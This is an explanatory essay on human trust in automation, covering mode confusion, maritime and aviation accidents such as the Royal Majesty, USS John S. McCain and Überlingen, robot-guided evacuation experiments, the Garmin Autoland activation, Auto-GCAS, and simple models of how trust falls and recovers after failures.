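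Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown this type of aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions during quiet periods. Most of the pilots handled routine tasks such as changing the route without difficulty.

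The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked them how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. If a pilot pulls the throttle levers back below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it, and one of the four who did mention it did not know why it was necessary. In a real aborted takeoff, a pilot might feel the levers moving and hold them back, so the answers are better evidence of what the pilots expected of the automation than of how many would have failed to stop.

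Later in the flight, the experimenters cut off the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though the glideslope indicator had disappeared from the display they were looking at.

The experimenters built the flight around known trouble spots, so these figures do not show how often pilots become confused in normal service. The aircraft is also an old design, although Barshi, in an article that cites work from 2024, writes that aviation still struggles with automation surprises. Sarter and Woods did not measure trust. They attributed the problems to gaps in the pilots' knowledge, which the pilots did not always know they had (one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this"), and to displays that made the automation's state hard to follow.

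### The right trust for the wrong mode

Mode confusion differs from ordinary overtrust because the person may know exactly how well the automation works in every mode, but apply the wrong piece of knowledge. Suppose that the automation succeeds with probability *r*₁ in the mode she believes it is in and *r*₂ in the other possible mode, and that the chance that she is right about the mode is *p*. The trust she should have is then

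*p* × *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₂.

A hypothetical navigation system keeps a ship on a safe course 99.9 per cent of the time with a satellite signal and 20 per cent without one. If the signal has a 98 per cent chance of being present, the officer's trust in the system should be about 0.983. That is enough in the open sea if the trust threshold is 0.95, but not near shoals if the threshold rises to 0.99. An officer who never considers that the signal may be lost will have trust of 0.999 and will leave the system in control in both places.

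This officer needs to know which mode the system is in. Teaching him more about satellite navigation would not help, because he already has *r*₁ and *r*₂ right.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket the following night with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a cable that came loose from the ship's GPS antenna about 52 minutes into the voyage.

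Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers sat. It also flagged its position data as invalid. The autopilot did not check for this flag because its designers, who worked for another manufacturer, had assumed that a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions. The map on the console still showed the ship on its planned track.

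In reality, wind and sea were pushing the ship west at an average of about half a knot. After more than 33 hours, it was 17 nautical miles off course.

The officers had two apparent safeguards, but neither could detect the error. They marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took that position from the same GPS receiver. The autopilot also sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead reckoning. This alarm had usually sounded on earlier voyages when GPS reception was poor, so the officers had some reason to think that silence meant a good signal. But the GPS receiver was now dead reckoning too, using the same speed and heading as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly.

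The letters on the receiver were there to see for more than a day. Other cues came in the last few hours.

| Time on 10 June | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 19:20 | A buoy passes on radar, but glare hides it from view | The chief officer assumes it is the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, which is actually about 15 miles away |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing |
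| By about 21:45 | The next buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| 22:20 to 22:25 | The ship veers suddenly, then runs aground | The second officer switches to manual steering |

The second officer explained that he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

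The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. For most of the voyage, "mode confusion" describes the problem better than "overtrust". The officers' trust would have been appropriate for a working GPS receiver, which was accurate to about 100 metres. They testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant. When reception was poor on earlier voyages, they had switched the autopilot, until the signal recovered, to a mode that did not follow GPS positions. They would probably have done something similar this time if they had noticed the change.

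That explanation does not cover the last two hours. By then the second officer had several reasons to doubt the map, and an officer with well-calibrated trust in GPS would have checked whether it was still working. His failure to check was automation bias. His false report also kept the master from investigating.

Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, put more emphasis on the display, which combined navigation data into a simple picture without showing the quality of the data. This helps explain why the map was so convincing. The ship's symbol looked equally precise whether its position came from satellites or from an estimate that was getting worse every hour.

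### The USS John S. McCain

The US destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Unlike the officers on the Royal Majesty, who were wrong about how the automation was working, the destroyer's crew were wrong about which of them was steering.

At 5:19 a.m., the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the engines at the same time. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, he ordered a second sailor, at the lee helm station, to take over the throttles while the helmsman kept the steering. While making the change on their touch screens, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helm as well. They also unlinked the throttles of the port and starboard engines.

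The helmsman believed that the ship had lost its steering. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that steering was available throughout, but from another station. Unequal thrust from the two engines then helped turn the ship into the tanker's path. The two vessels collided at 5:24, and ten sailors died.

The collision is a clear case of mode confusion, but it is doubtful that it was a failure of trust. More accurate trust in the steering system would not have told the helmsman which station controlled it, although he might have checked sooner if he had been more confident that the machinery worked. The investigators' main findings do not concern trust. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The US Navy found that nobody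 on the bridge team was properly trained to use the console when steering failed. Some of the sailors had come from a ship with significantly different steering controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

The accidents also show that people need two kinds of information. The Royal Majesty's officers needed to see where the ship's position data was coming from, and the McCain's crew needed every station to show who controlled the steering and each throttle.

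Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, argue that drivers of partly automated cars should be able to tell with one short glance whether a function is on. In two cars they examined, a steering-wheel symbol only changed from green to grey when the automatic steering was switched on but not working properly. Without a sound, a driver who is properly watching the road may not notice until the car drifts. The paper critiques designs then on sale and does not test how often drivers missed the change.

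### Making modes easier to follow

Louder or clearer signals are the obvious remedy for unnoticed mode changes. The NTSB concluded that the Royal Majesty's officers would have learned of the antenna problem soon after leaving port if the GPS alarm had continued until someone silenced it, or if the installer had connected the receiver to an external alarm. This conclusion covers only one accident, but it is convincing because the officers had responded to loud alarms before. The pilots' failure to notice that the glideslope indicator had vanished also suggests that designers should signal a failure by making something appear rather than disappear.

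Some experimental support comes from much simpler machines. In 1992 Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton found that people editing text made fewer mode errors when they had to hold down a foot pedal to stay in a mode than when they switched modes with a key. A pedal only works for modes the person chooses, though, and many of the pilots' surprises came from mode changes they had not commanded.

A sound for every mode change would soon become a nuisance. If an aircraft changes mode 20 times per flight and the crew miss an important change once in 50 flights, only one chime in 1,000 will alert them to an important change they would have missed. Designers could reserve sound for changes that nobody commanded or that make the automation less capable. Even a useful alarm can become a nuisance. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm normally sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the keel,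 but the crew set it to zero in port to stop it from sounding constantly. It was still at zero when the ship ran aground. At the usual setting, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes earlier.

Having fewer modes means fewer of these interruptions, because there are fewer changes to announce. After the grounding, the autopilot's manufacturer took steps to prevent anyone from connecting it to a GPS receiver capable of dead reckoning, which removed the hidden mode. The US Navy announced in 2019 that it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, as Professional Mariner reports. Nobody has shown by experiment how many accidents such changes prevent.

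Removing modes also takes away options that experts use. Sarter and Woods asked pilots to intercept a radio course shortly after takeoff. Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots chose a quick method that let them keep looking up, while five of the six trainees chose a slower one that required programming the computer. A simpler system might have prevented some confusion, but it could also have forced the experienced pilots to use the slower method.

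### Cross-checks and acknowledgements

A cross-check against an independent source can reveal a wrong mode even if every mode display fails. The Royal Majesty had such a source in Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used transmitters on land. Loran-C gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier in the voyage. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found a difference of only about a mile. This is hard to believe, since the ship would already have been about 14 miles off course if it had drifted steadily. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

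People tend to check less after a system has run for a long time without errors, so it makes sense to automate the comparison between the two positioning systems. The NTSB thought that an alarm comparing them might have prevented the accident. How often it interrupted the crew would depend on how large a difference triggered it. Near Bermuda, the officers expected the two positions to differ by up to a mile even when both systems worked, so an alarm set at 200 metres would have produced constant false alarms. An alarm set at 1.5 miles would have avoided most of these and, with a drift of half a knot, would still have caught the error within about five hours.

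When one person transfers control to another, the corresponding safeguard is to require an acknowledgement. Pilots do this aloud when handing over the controls. The John S. McCain's steering system had a safeguard against accidental transfers, but the crew were using a backup manual mode that removed it, and the NTSB concluded that this made the accidental transfer possible. This is good evidence that the safeguard would have helped in this case, but it doesn't show how well acknowledgements work in general.

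An acknowledgement takes only a moment, but it interrupts both people, often when they are already busy. Sarter and Woods considered requiring every team member, human and machine, to agree to each instruction before it took effect, but objected that this would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. Requiring agreement only for transfers of control would cause far fewer interruptions.

Designers also have to make sure that acknowledging a message does nothing else. On the Royal Majesty, officers had found by trial and error that acknowledging the position alarm before changing the autopilot's mode made the autopilot accept the faulty GPS position. Any system that requires both people to agree also needs an override, because someone who has collapsed at one station cannot release the controls to the other person.

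## How does trust fail in an emergency?

In an emergency, people have little time to act, and a mistake can be fatal. They may have few ways to check the automation's output, and smoke, injury or lack of oxygen can impair their judgement. The automation may also face conditions its designers never planned for. For example, an earthquake can make a robot's map of a building useless, as Nayyar and Wagner (2023) point out in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*.

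In an emergency, trust fails when people follow a bad instruction or override a good one. Either error can cause harm within a minute, whereas too much trust during routine monitoring may go unnoticed for months. Panic seldom causes these errors. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik et al., 2023) reports that most people in emergencies move calmly to an exit and follow directions closely, so their safety depends heavily on whether the directions are right.

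### A robot in a smoky corridor

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, reports the best-known experiment on how trust fails in an emergency. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 26 participants to a conference room, navigating badly for half of them. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) explains that a hidden researcher steered the robot, and that when it navigated badly, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before moving on.

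The participants then closed the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the experimenters filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost.

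Another 16 people took part in smaller follow-up studies. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said that it had broken down. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way during the emergency itself. Of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World, so 11 of the 16 people in the follow-up studies followed it. Participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then, most of those directed to the dark room did not leave by the safe way they had come in.

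The result for the 13 people with the bad guide is striking but imprecise. Even if only 79 per cent of people would follow such a robot, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all 13 would do so.

### Did they trust the robot?

In the main experiment, following the robot was not clearly a mistake. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the corridor participants had come in through was full of smoke. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room might still direct people correctly to a fire exit. People's responses to the dark room instruction are better evidence of overtrust because the instruction was visibly bad, but very few people received it.

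The danger was also staged. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that several participants dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, while others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Someone who thinks the fire is fake risks nothing by following the robot. Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed it whether or not they found the experiment realistic. But almost everyone followed it, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of realism.

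Participants may have followed the robot because they were obeying the experimenter. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) suggested that the robot stood in for the person who had told them to follow it. The experimenters similarly thought the robot might have become an "authority figure". This objection bears more on why participants followed the robot than on whether people would follow one in a real emergency. A guide robot in a real office block would also have the authority of whoever installed it, and people there might obey it for the same reason.

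A simpler possibility is that many participants did not realise they had a choice. In the survey, many said they had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues accept that in that case the situation may not have involved trust. Although 81 per cent of participants agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, they may have worked this out afterwards from what they had done.

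Online experiments by some of the same researchers support this explanation. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), people had to find their way out of a virtual maze, and the experimenters asked them beforehand whether they wanted a robot guide. Self-reported trust was 53 per cent lower after a robot had guided them badly. In a version where participants had to escape within 30 seconds to "survive", a single failure halved the number who chose to follow the robot again. The maze lacked real smoke and differed from the corridor in many other ways, but the experimenters also presented the robot as one of two options, which nobody did in the corridor. If that explains why people behaved differently, brighter exit signs might protect them better than warnings about robots.

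Later studies have partly replicated the result. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm while 14 people aged 20 to 65 were reading in an office, and 12 of them followed a robot to an unfamiliar exit that was farther away. This suggests that the original result was not limited to students. But the robot had made no mistakes beforehand, so the study could not show whether people would overlook a robot's mistakes.

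Nayyar and Wagner report that in their simulated evacuations, most people followed the crowd rather than the robot when the crowd ran towards a different exit. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people were more likely to follow the robot against the crowd when it gave an explanation. An explanation could be just as persuasive when the robot is wrong.

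*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment designed to address the objection about obedience. Participants first explore a university building freely, and the robot tells them that they may use any exit. In a second building, the robot gets lost twice before a gunman attacks. It then gives a series of bad recommendations and finally tries to lead participants towards an exit near the gunman, although they have seen other people escape through closer exits. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts. The paper describes the method but does not report how many participants followed the robot. Alan Wagner helped run the original experiment and co-wrote all these later studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

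*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2016) reports the original team's conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. The team's follow-up studies suggest that the timing of that indication matters. Some participants followed the robot minutes after an experimenter had told them it was broken. A robot that has lost its way should probably stop pointing, because an earlier warning has less influence than a lit arm in a smoky corridor.

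### The aircraft that landed itself

Nobody trained the people in the corridor to work with the robot. Pilots know their equipment much better, and in one emergency two pilots seem to have relied on it deliberately. On 20 December 2025, they were flying a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. As the plane climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and the pilots put on oxygen masks.

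The aircraft had two Garmin emergency systems. Emergency Descent Mode takes an aircraft down to thicker air when cabin pressure is abnormally low. Autoland chooses an airport, flies there and lands. A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button, but according to The Air Current, it also starts by itself in some cases, such as when Emergency Descent Mode has been running for some time. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both systems engaged automatically. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) describes this as the first activation of Autoland in service.

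The pilots were conscious and could have taken over. In a statement quoted by AIN, the operator's chief executive said they decided to leave the system engaged, monitor it and try to communicate. He cited cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots apparently could not keep the parts of the automation they wanted and do the rest themselves.

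This reasoning fits the earlier rule for stepping in. Flying by hand through cloud and ice would have reduced the pilots' own chance of success, so they needed less trust in Autoland to justify leaving it on. The same weather could have made Autoland less likely to succeed, which was a good reason to keep watching it. They had time to do so, because a descent from 23,000 feet to a runway takes many minutes. If the statement is accurate, the pilots relied on Autoland while supervising it.

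The account comes from the pilots' employer, which had an interest in presenting the choice as careful. Lack of oxygen can also impair people's judgement without their noticing, although the masks should have prevented this. Blackhawk, the company that installed Autoland, called this level of autonomy "operational and proven", but one safe landing is very weak evidence of how often the system will work, because even a system that failed half of the time would have a 50 per cent chance of landing safely on its first attempt.

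AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* makes clear that Autoland's automated radio messages falsely reported that the pilot was incapacitated. Autoland's designers had a reasonable basis for the message, since pilots who can fly would usually be expected to cancel an emergency landing they had not asked for. But the system can detect little difference between two pilots who deliberately leave the controls alone and two who have fainted, so the design treated the pilots' reliance on Autoland as evidence of incapacity.

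The message misled people outside the aircraft about who was in charge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, so the crew may have been unable to correct the message. At least one news report said at first that the pilot had been incapacitated, and Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) later carried a correction. The emergency puzzled the local fire department, according to a television report cited in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

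Assuming that nobody can fly the aircraft is the safer mistake for a controller, because he will clear other traffic out of its way. But he would also expect it to stay on Autoland's route, even though the pilots could have taken over at any moment. If more crews use Autoland as this one did, controllers may also start to doubt its message and respond less urgently when a pilot really has collapsed. One remedy would be for Autoland to report only what it can establish, which is that it is flying the aircraft and the crew has not responded. If pilots had a button to confirm they were conscious, Autoland could report that too.

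### Überlingen

Unlike the King Air's crew, who had one automated system to assess, the crew of a Russian airliner had to choose between a machine and a person on the night of 1 July 2002. Their Tupolev 154, with 69 people on board, was at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was approaching from the left at the same height.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to another aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, describes what happened next.

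| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the crew start to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent"; the captain obeys |
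| 13 | | The crew radio that they are descending, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keep descending | |

The collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. One of the Tupolev's pilots had twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but he had no assigned role on that flight. The first time, the captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down".

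The BFU suggested three reasons for the captain's decision. He may have had high expectations of the controller, or doubted that TCAS entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The investigators could not tell which applied. The first two concern trust and the third is a gap in knowledge, so Überlingen was probably a trust failure.

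The controller spoke seven seconds before the resolution advisory, and the BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first. By the time TCAS issued its climb advisory, the crew were already carrying out his instruction. He then repeated the instruction, which made it seem right. He also told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

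The captain's trust in air traffic control might have been well founded on most nights, but the Tupolev's crew had no way of knowing about the problems on this one. While a colleague rested, a single controller was covering two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar display, and his telephone lines were not working properly. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring him but could not get through.

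### Why one crew's good judgement is not enough

Better calibration might not have solved the captain's problem. Even if he had known exactly how reliable TCAS and the controller were, the safest choice would still have depended on what the other crew did. The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so its crew would have stayed level if they had ignored TCAS.

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing ignores TCAS and stays level |
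|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs** | The aircraft separate | The Tupolev should pass above |
| **Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | Both descend and collide | The Tupolev passes below |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 1,110 feet below their original height. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet beneath it. Although the controller's instruction came late, it would have prevented the collision if both crews had ignored TCAS. According to the BFU report, quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, there would also have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

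Suppose that in conflicts like this one, each crew independently obeys TCAS with probability *q*. The dangerous combination occurs when the crew with the controller's instruction ignores TCAS and the other crew obeys it, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). This happens in 9 per cent of these conflicts if 90 per cent of crews obey, and in 25 per cent, the maximum, if half obey. It never happens if all crews obey or none do. In this situation, a safety system that half of its users trust can therefore be more dangerous than one that nobody trusts. If every crew ignored TCAS, however, they would lose its protection when a controller misses a conflict, so the sensible rule is for everyone to obey.

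No such clear rule existed in 2002. Albright (2012) notes that US regulations already required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, did not address the subject. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had nearly collided after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. The Tupolev's manual contradicted itself. One passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when contact with controllers was lost.

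In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS resolution advisories whatever a controller told them. MiGFlug reports that ICAO changed its regulations accordingly in November 2003. In May 2004, the BFU asked for uniform and unambiguous procedures under which pilots would respond to an advisory immediately, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and would never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception is needed because TCAS cannot account for every danger, such as high ground below an aircraft when the advisory is to descend.

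A rule of precedence takes a decision away from the person on the spot, which is not always desirable. The King Air's crew had minutes to decide and could watch the results, and no other crew's safety depended on predicting their choice. An emergency like theirs leaves room for judgement, provided that the crew can tell others what they have decided. A fixed rule is better suited to an emergency like the one at Überlingen, where the captain had seconds to decide and his choice was safe only if it was compatible with the other crew's.

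Pilots may still disobey a rule they know. Pritchett and Hansman's *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* found that, in simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, pilots agreed with automatic alerts significantly more when the display was consistent with the alert. An instruction to climb is harder to accept when the system's display seems to show that descending is safe. The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft on their TCAS display for well over a minute before the collision. The BFU considered this use of the display incompatible with the design of TCAS, which is meant to draw the crew's attention only when it gives an advisory.

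Practice should help too. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a TCAS course but had never practised with the system in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had done so, but their exercises did not include a controller who contradicted TCAS. Controllers also need to know when a crew are following an advisory. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the radio frequency was busy. Equipment that would have sent the information to the ground automatically was not yet in use worldwide.

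### Automation that acts without asking

Pilots can refuse an instruction from TCAS. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in September 2014, flies the escape maneuver itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts without waiting for the pilot's approval because a pilot who has blacked out in a tight turn cannot give it, and one who is disoriented may wrongly refuse.

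ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a presentation for air safety investigators, argues that distrust of automation is often "the killer". It cites the long delay in introducing Auto-GCAS and the 2015 crash of a US Army Black Hawk helicopter off Florida, which killed 11 people. The crew became disoriented in fog at night. They had set up an automatic hover, but it could not help until they engaged it, and they did so far too late. Distrust is one explanation, but they may also have been too busy, or not have realised how much trouble they were in.

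With Auto-GCAS, the pilot effectively makes the decision before takeoff, by leaving the system on or switching it off. Needless activations strongly affect that decision. Suppose the system prevents one crash in every 100,000 flights and pulls up needlessly once in every 1,000. It is worth leaving on if a crash is more than 100 times as bad as a needless pull-up. That is easily true if the pull-up is only an irritation, but it may not be in close formation or under fire, where a sudden climb could itself be deadly.

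However, a pilot's own experience will be misleading. In 2,000 flights, she can expect two needless activations but has only a 2 per cent chance of being saved by the system, so nearly everything she sees for herself will count against it. She will have to learn about its benefits from demonstrations, training and other pilots before she needs it.

For the Air Force's test pilots, trust in Auto-GCAS depended on the absence of nuisance activations, an escape manoeuvre like the one a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of the study, which covered stories and reputation as well as the system itself. Niedober and colleagues (2014), who studied the system's development from the engineers' side, credit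 its success partly to the close alignment between engineers and test pilots, and conclude that the design and testing promoted well-calibrated trust. Engineers may be biased in favour of their own work, and interviews cannot show how much each needless activation reduces trust. But the findings broadly agree with what experiments on false alarms would predict.

Designers can prevent most needless activations by making the system wait until the last moment when it can still save the aircraft. By then, a competent pilot who is flying low on purpose will usually have pulled up. But waiting leaves less room for error in the map or the predicted path, so a system that waits too long will miss some crashes it could have prevented. If the designers in the invented example cut needless activations to one in 50,000 flights and still prevented nine out of ten of the crashes, leaving the system on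 would be justified if a crash were at least about 2.2 times as bad as a needless pull-up. The later trigger would save fewer of the aircraft that fly with the system on, but it could save more in total if enough pilots then chose not to switch the system off.

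## How does a failure change trust when normal work resumes?

Automation that has failed usually goes back into service. Until then, a person does its work by hand and often has plenty of time to decide how much of that work to return to it. She can check the repair, try the automation on something unimportant, or watch it closely for a day. But she starts with the trust she has left after the failure, which may have little to do with how well the automation works now.

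In 1992 Lee and Moray studied how trust changed among operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Their trust fell after a fault and then recovered gradually. Lee and Moray described this pattern with a "trust transfer function", an equation in which trust depends on its own previous level, on how well the plant is performing and on whether a fault has occurred. Because part of the previous level carries over, a fault can keep trust low for some time after the plant is working properly again.

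### Trust and self-confidence

Whether an operator uses automation depends on both her trust in it and her confidence in doing the job herself. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracked ratings of trust and self-confidence through four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that people generally used the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and otherwise worked by hand.

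This is close to the earlier rule that a person whose own chance of success is *m* should take over when her trust in the automation falls below *m* − *c*/*B*. If the burden of manual control is tiny compared with the loss at stake, *c*/*B* is close to zero, and she should take over whenever she trusts herself more than the automation. If manual control is tiring or keeps her from other work, she should leave the automation on even when she thinks she would do slightly better.

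Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand. The rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible.

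The operators who stayed with manual control may have done so because they overestimated their own skill, not because they distrusted the automation. If so, evidence about the automation's reliability would correct their estimate of the automation but not their estimate of themselves.

### Counting successes and failures

A simple model of how trust falls and recovers comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It keeps two running totals, α for successes and β for failures, and predicts that

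trust = α / (α + β).

The starting values of α and β represent what the person expects before using the automation. Each success then adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to β. (The model treats trust as a beta distribution, a type of curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average.)

Suppose a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 5 to β. These weights and the starting values in the table are invented.

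| Point in time | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| After one failure | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| After 15 successes | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| After 45 successes | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |

One failure costs 0.30 of trust. It takes 15 successes to get back to 0.80 and another 30 to reach 0.90.

A more experienced operator might have the same trust of 0.90, but with α at 90 and β at 10. The same failure would lower her trust only to 0.86. Experience makes the fall smaller in this model, but it doesn't shorten the recovery. She would still need 45 successes to get back to 0.90, because trust of 0.90 requires α to be nine times β, and the failure has added 5 to β.

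The weights also determine where trust ends up. If the automation always succeeds with probability *r*, and *w*ₛ and *w*f are the weights of a success and a failure, trust eventually settles at

*rw*ₛ / (*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*f).

If a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 5, trust in automation that succeeds 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.64, however long the person uses it. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.90.

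A failure can deserve extra weight in a person's estimate of the automation's reliability because it may be a sign of a lasting fault that will cause more failures. The harm it does is a weaker reason. Failures do more harm than successes do good, but the rule for stepping in already accounts for that harm in *B*, so a person who also lowers her estimate because of it counts the harm twice.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. They steered with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images with help from an imperfect automatic detector. After every trial, they rated their trust. To predict one person's trust, the model used data from the other 38 people, that person's first ten ratings and then one new rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for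 a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model that infers trust from performance and behaviour.

The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang left out the behavioural data it normally uses, such as the person's interventions. They also didn't compare their model with the simplest prediction, that trust stays at its last reported level. That prediction might have done well, since most people's trust stabilised after the early trials.

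Failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did, but the model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang called some participants "oscillators", because their trust swung widely, and others "disbelievers", including four people who reported very low trust almost throughout.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is the operating mode. Suppose an autopilot makes a mistake during a landing, and the pilot's trust falls from 0.90 to 0.60, as in the table. The autopilot then performs well on 45 cruises while she lands the aircraft by hand. The model puts her trust back at 0.90, although she hasn't seen the autopilot land again. If she kept separate totals for each mode, her trust in its landings would still be 0.60.

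Real people probably do something in between, since operators in process-control experiments lost trust in a faulty controller but not in similar, independent ones. *TIP* (2023), which extends trust modelling to teams of several people and robots, mentions a model by Soh and colleagues that predicts trust in a robot across different tasks. Such a model would suit operating modes better than a single pair of totals.

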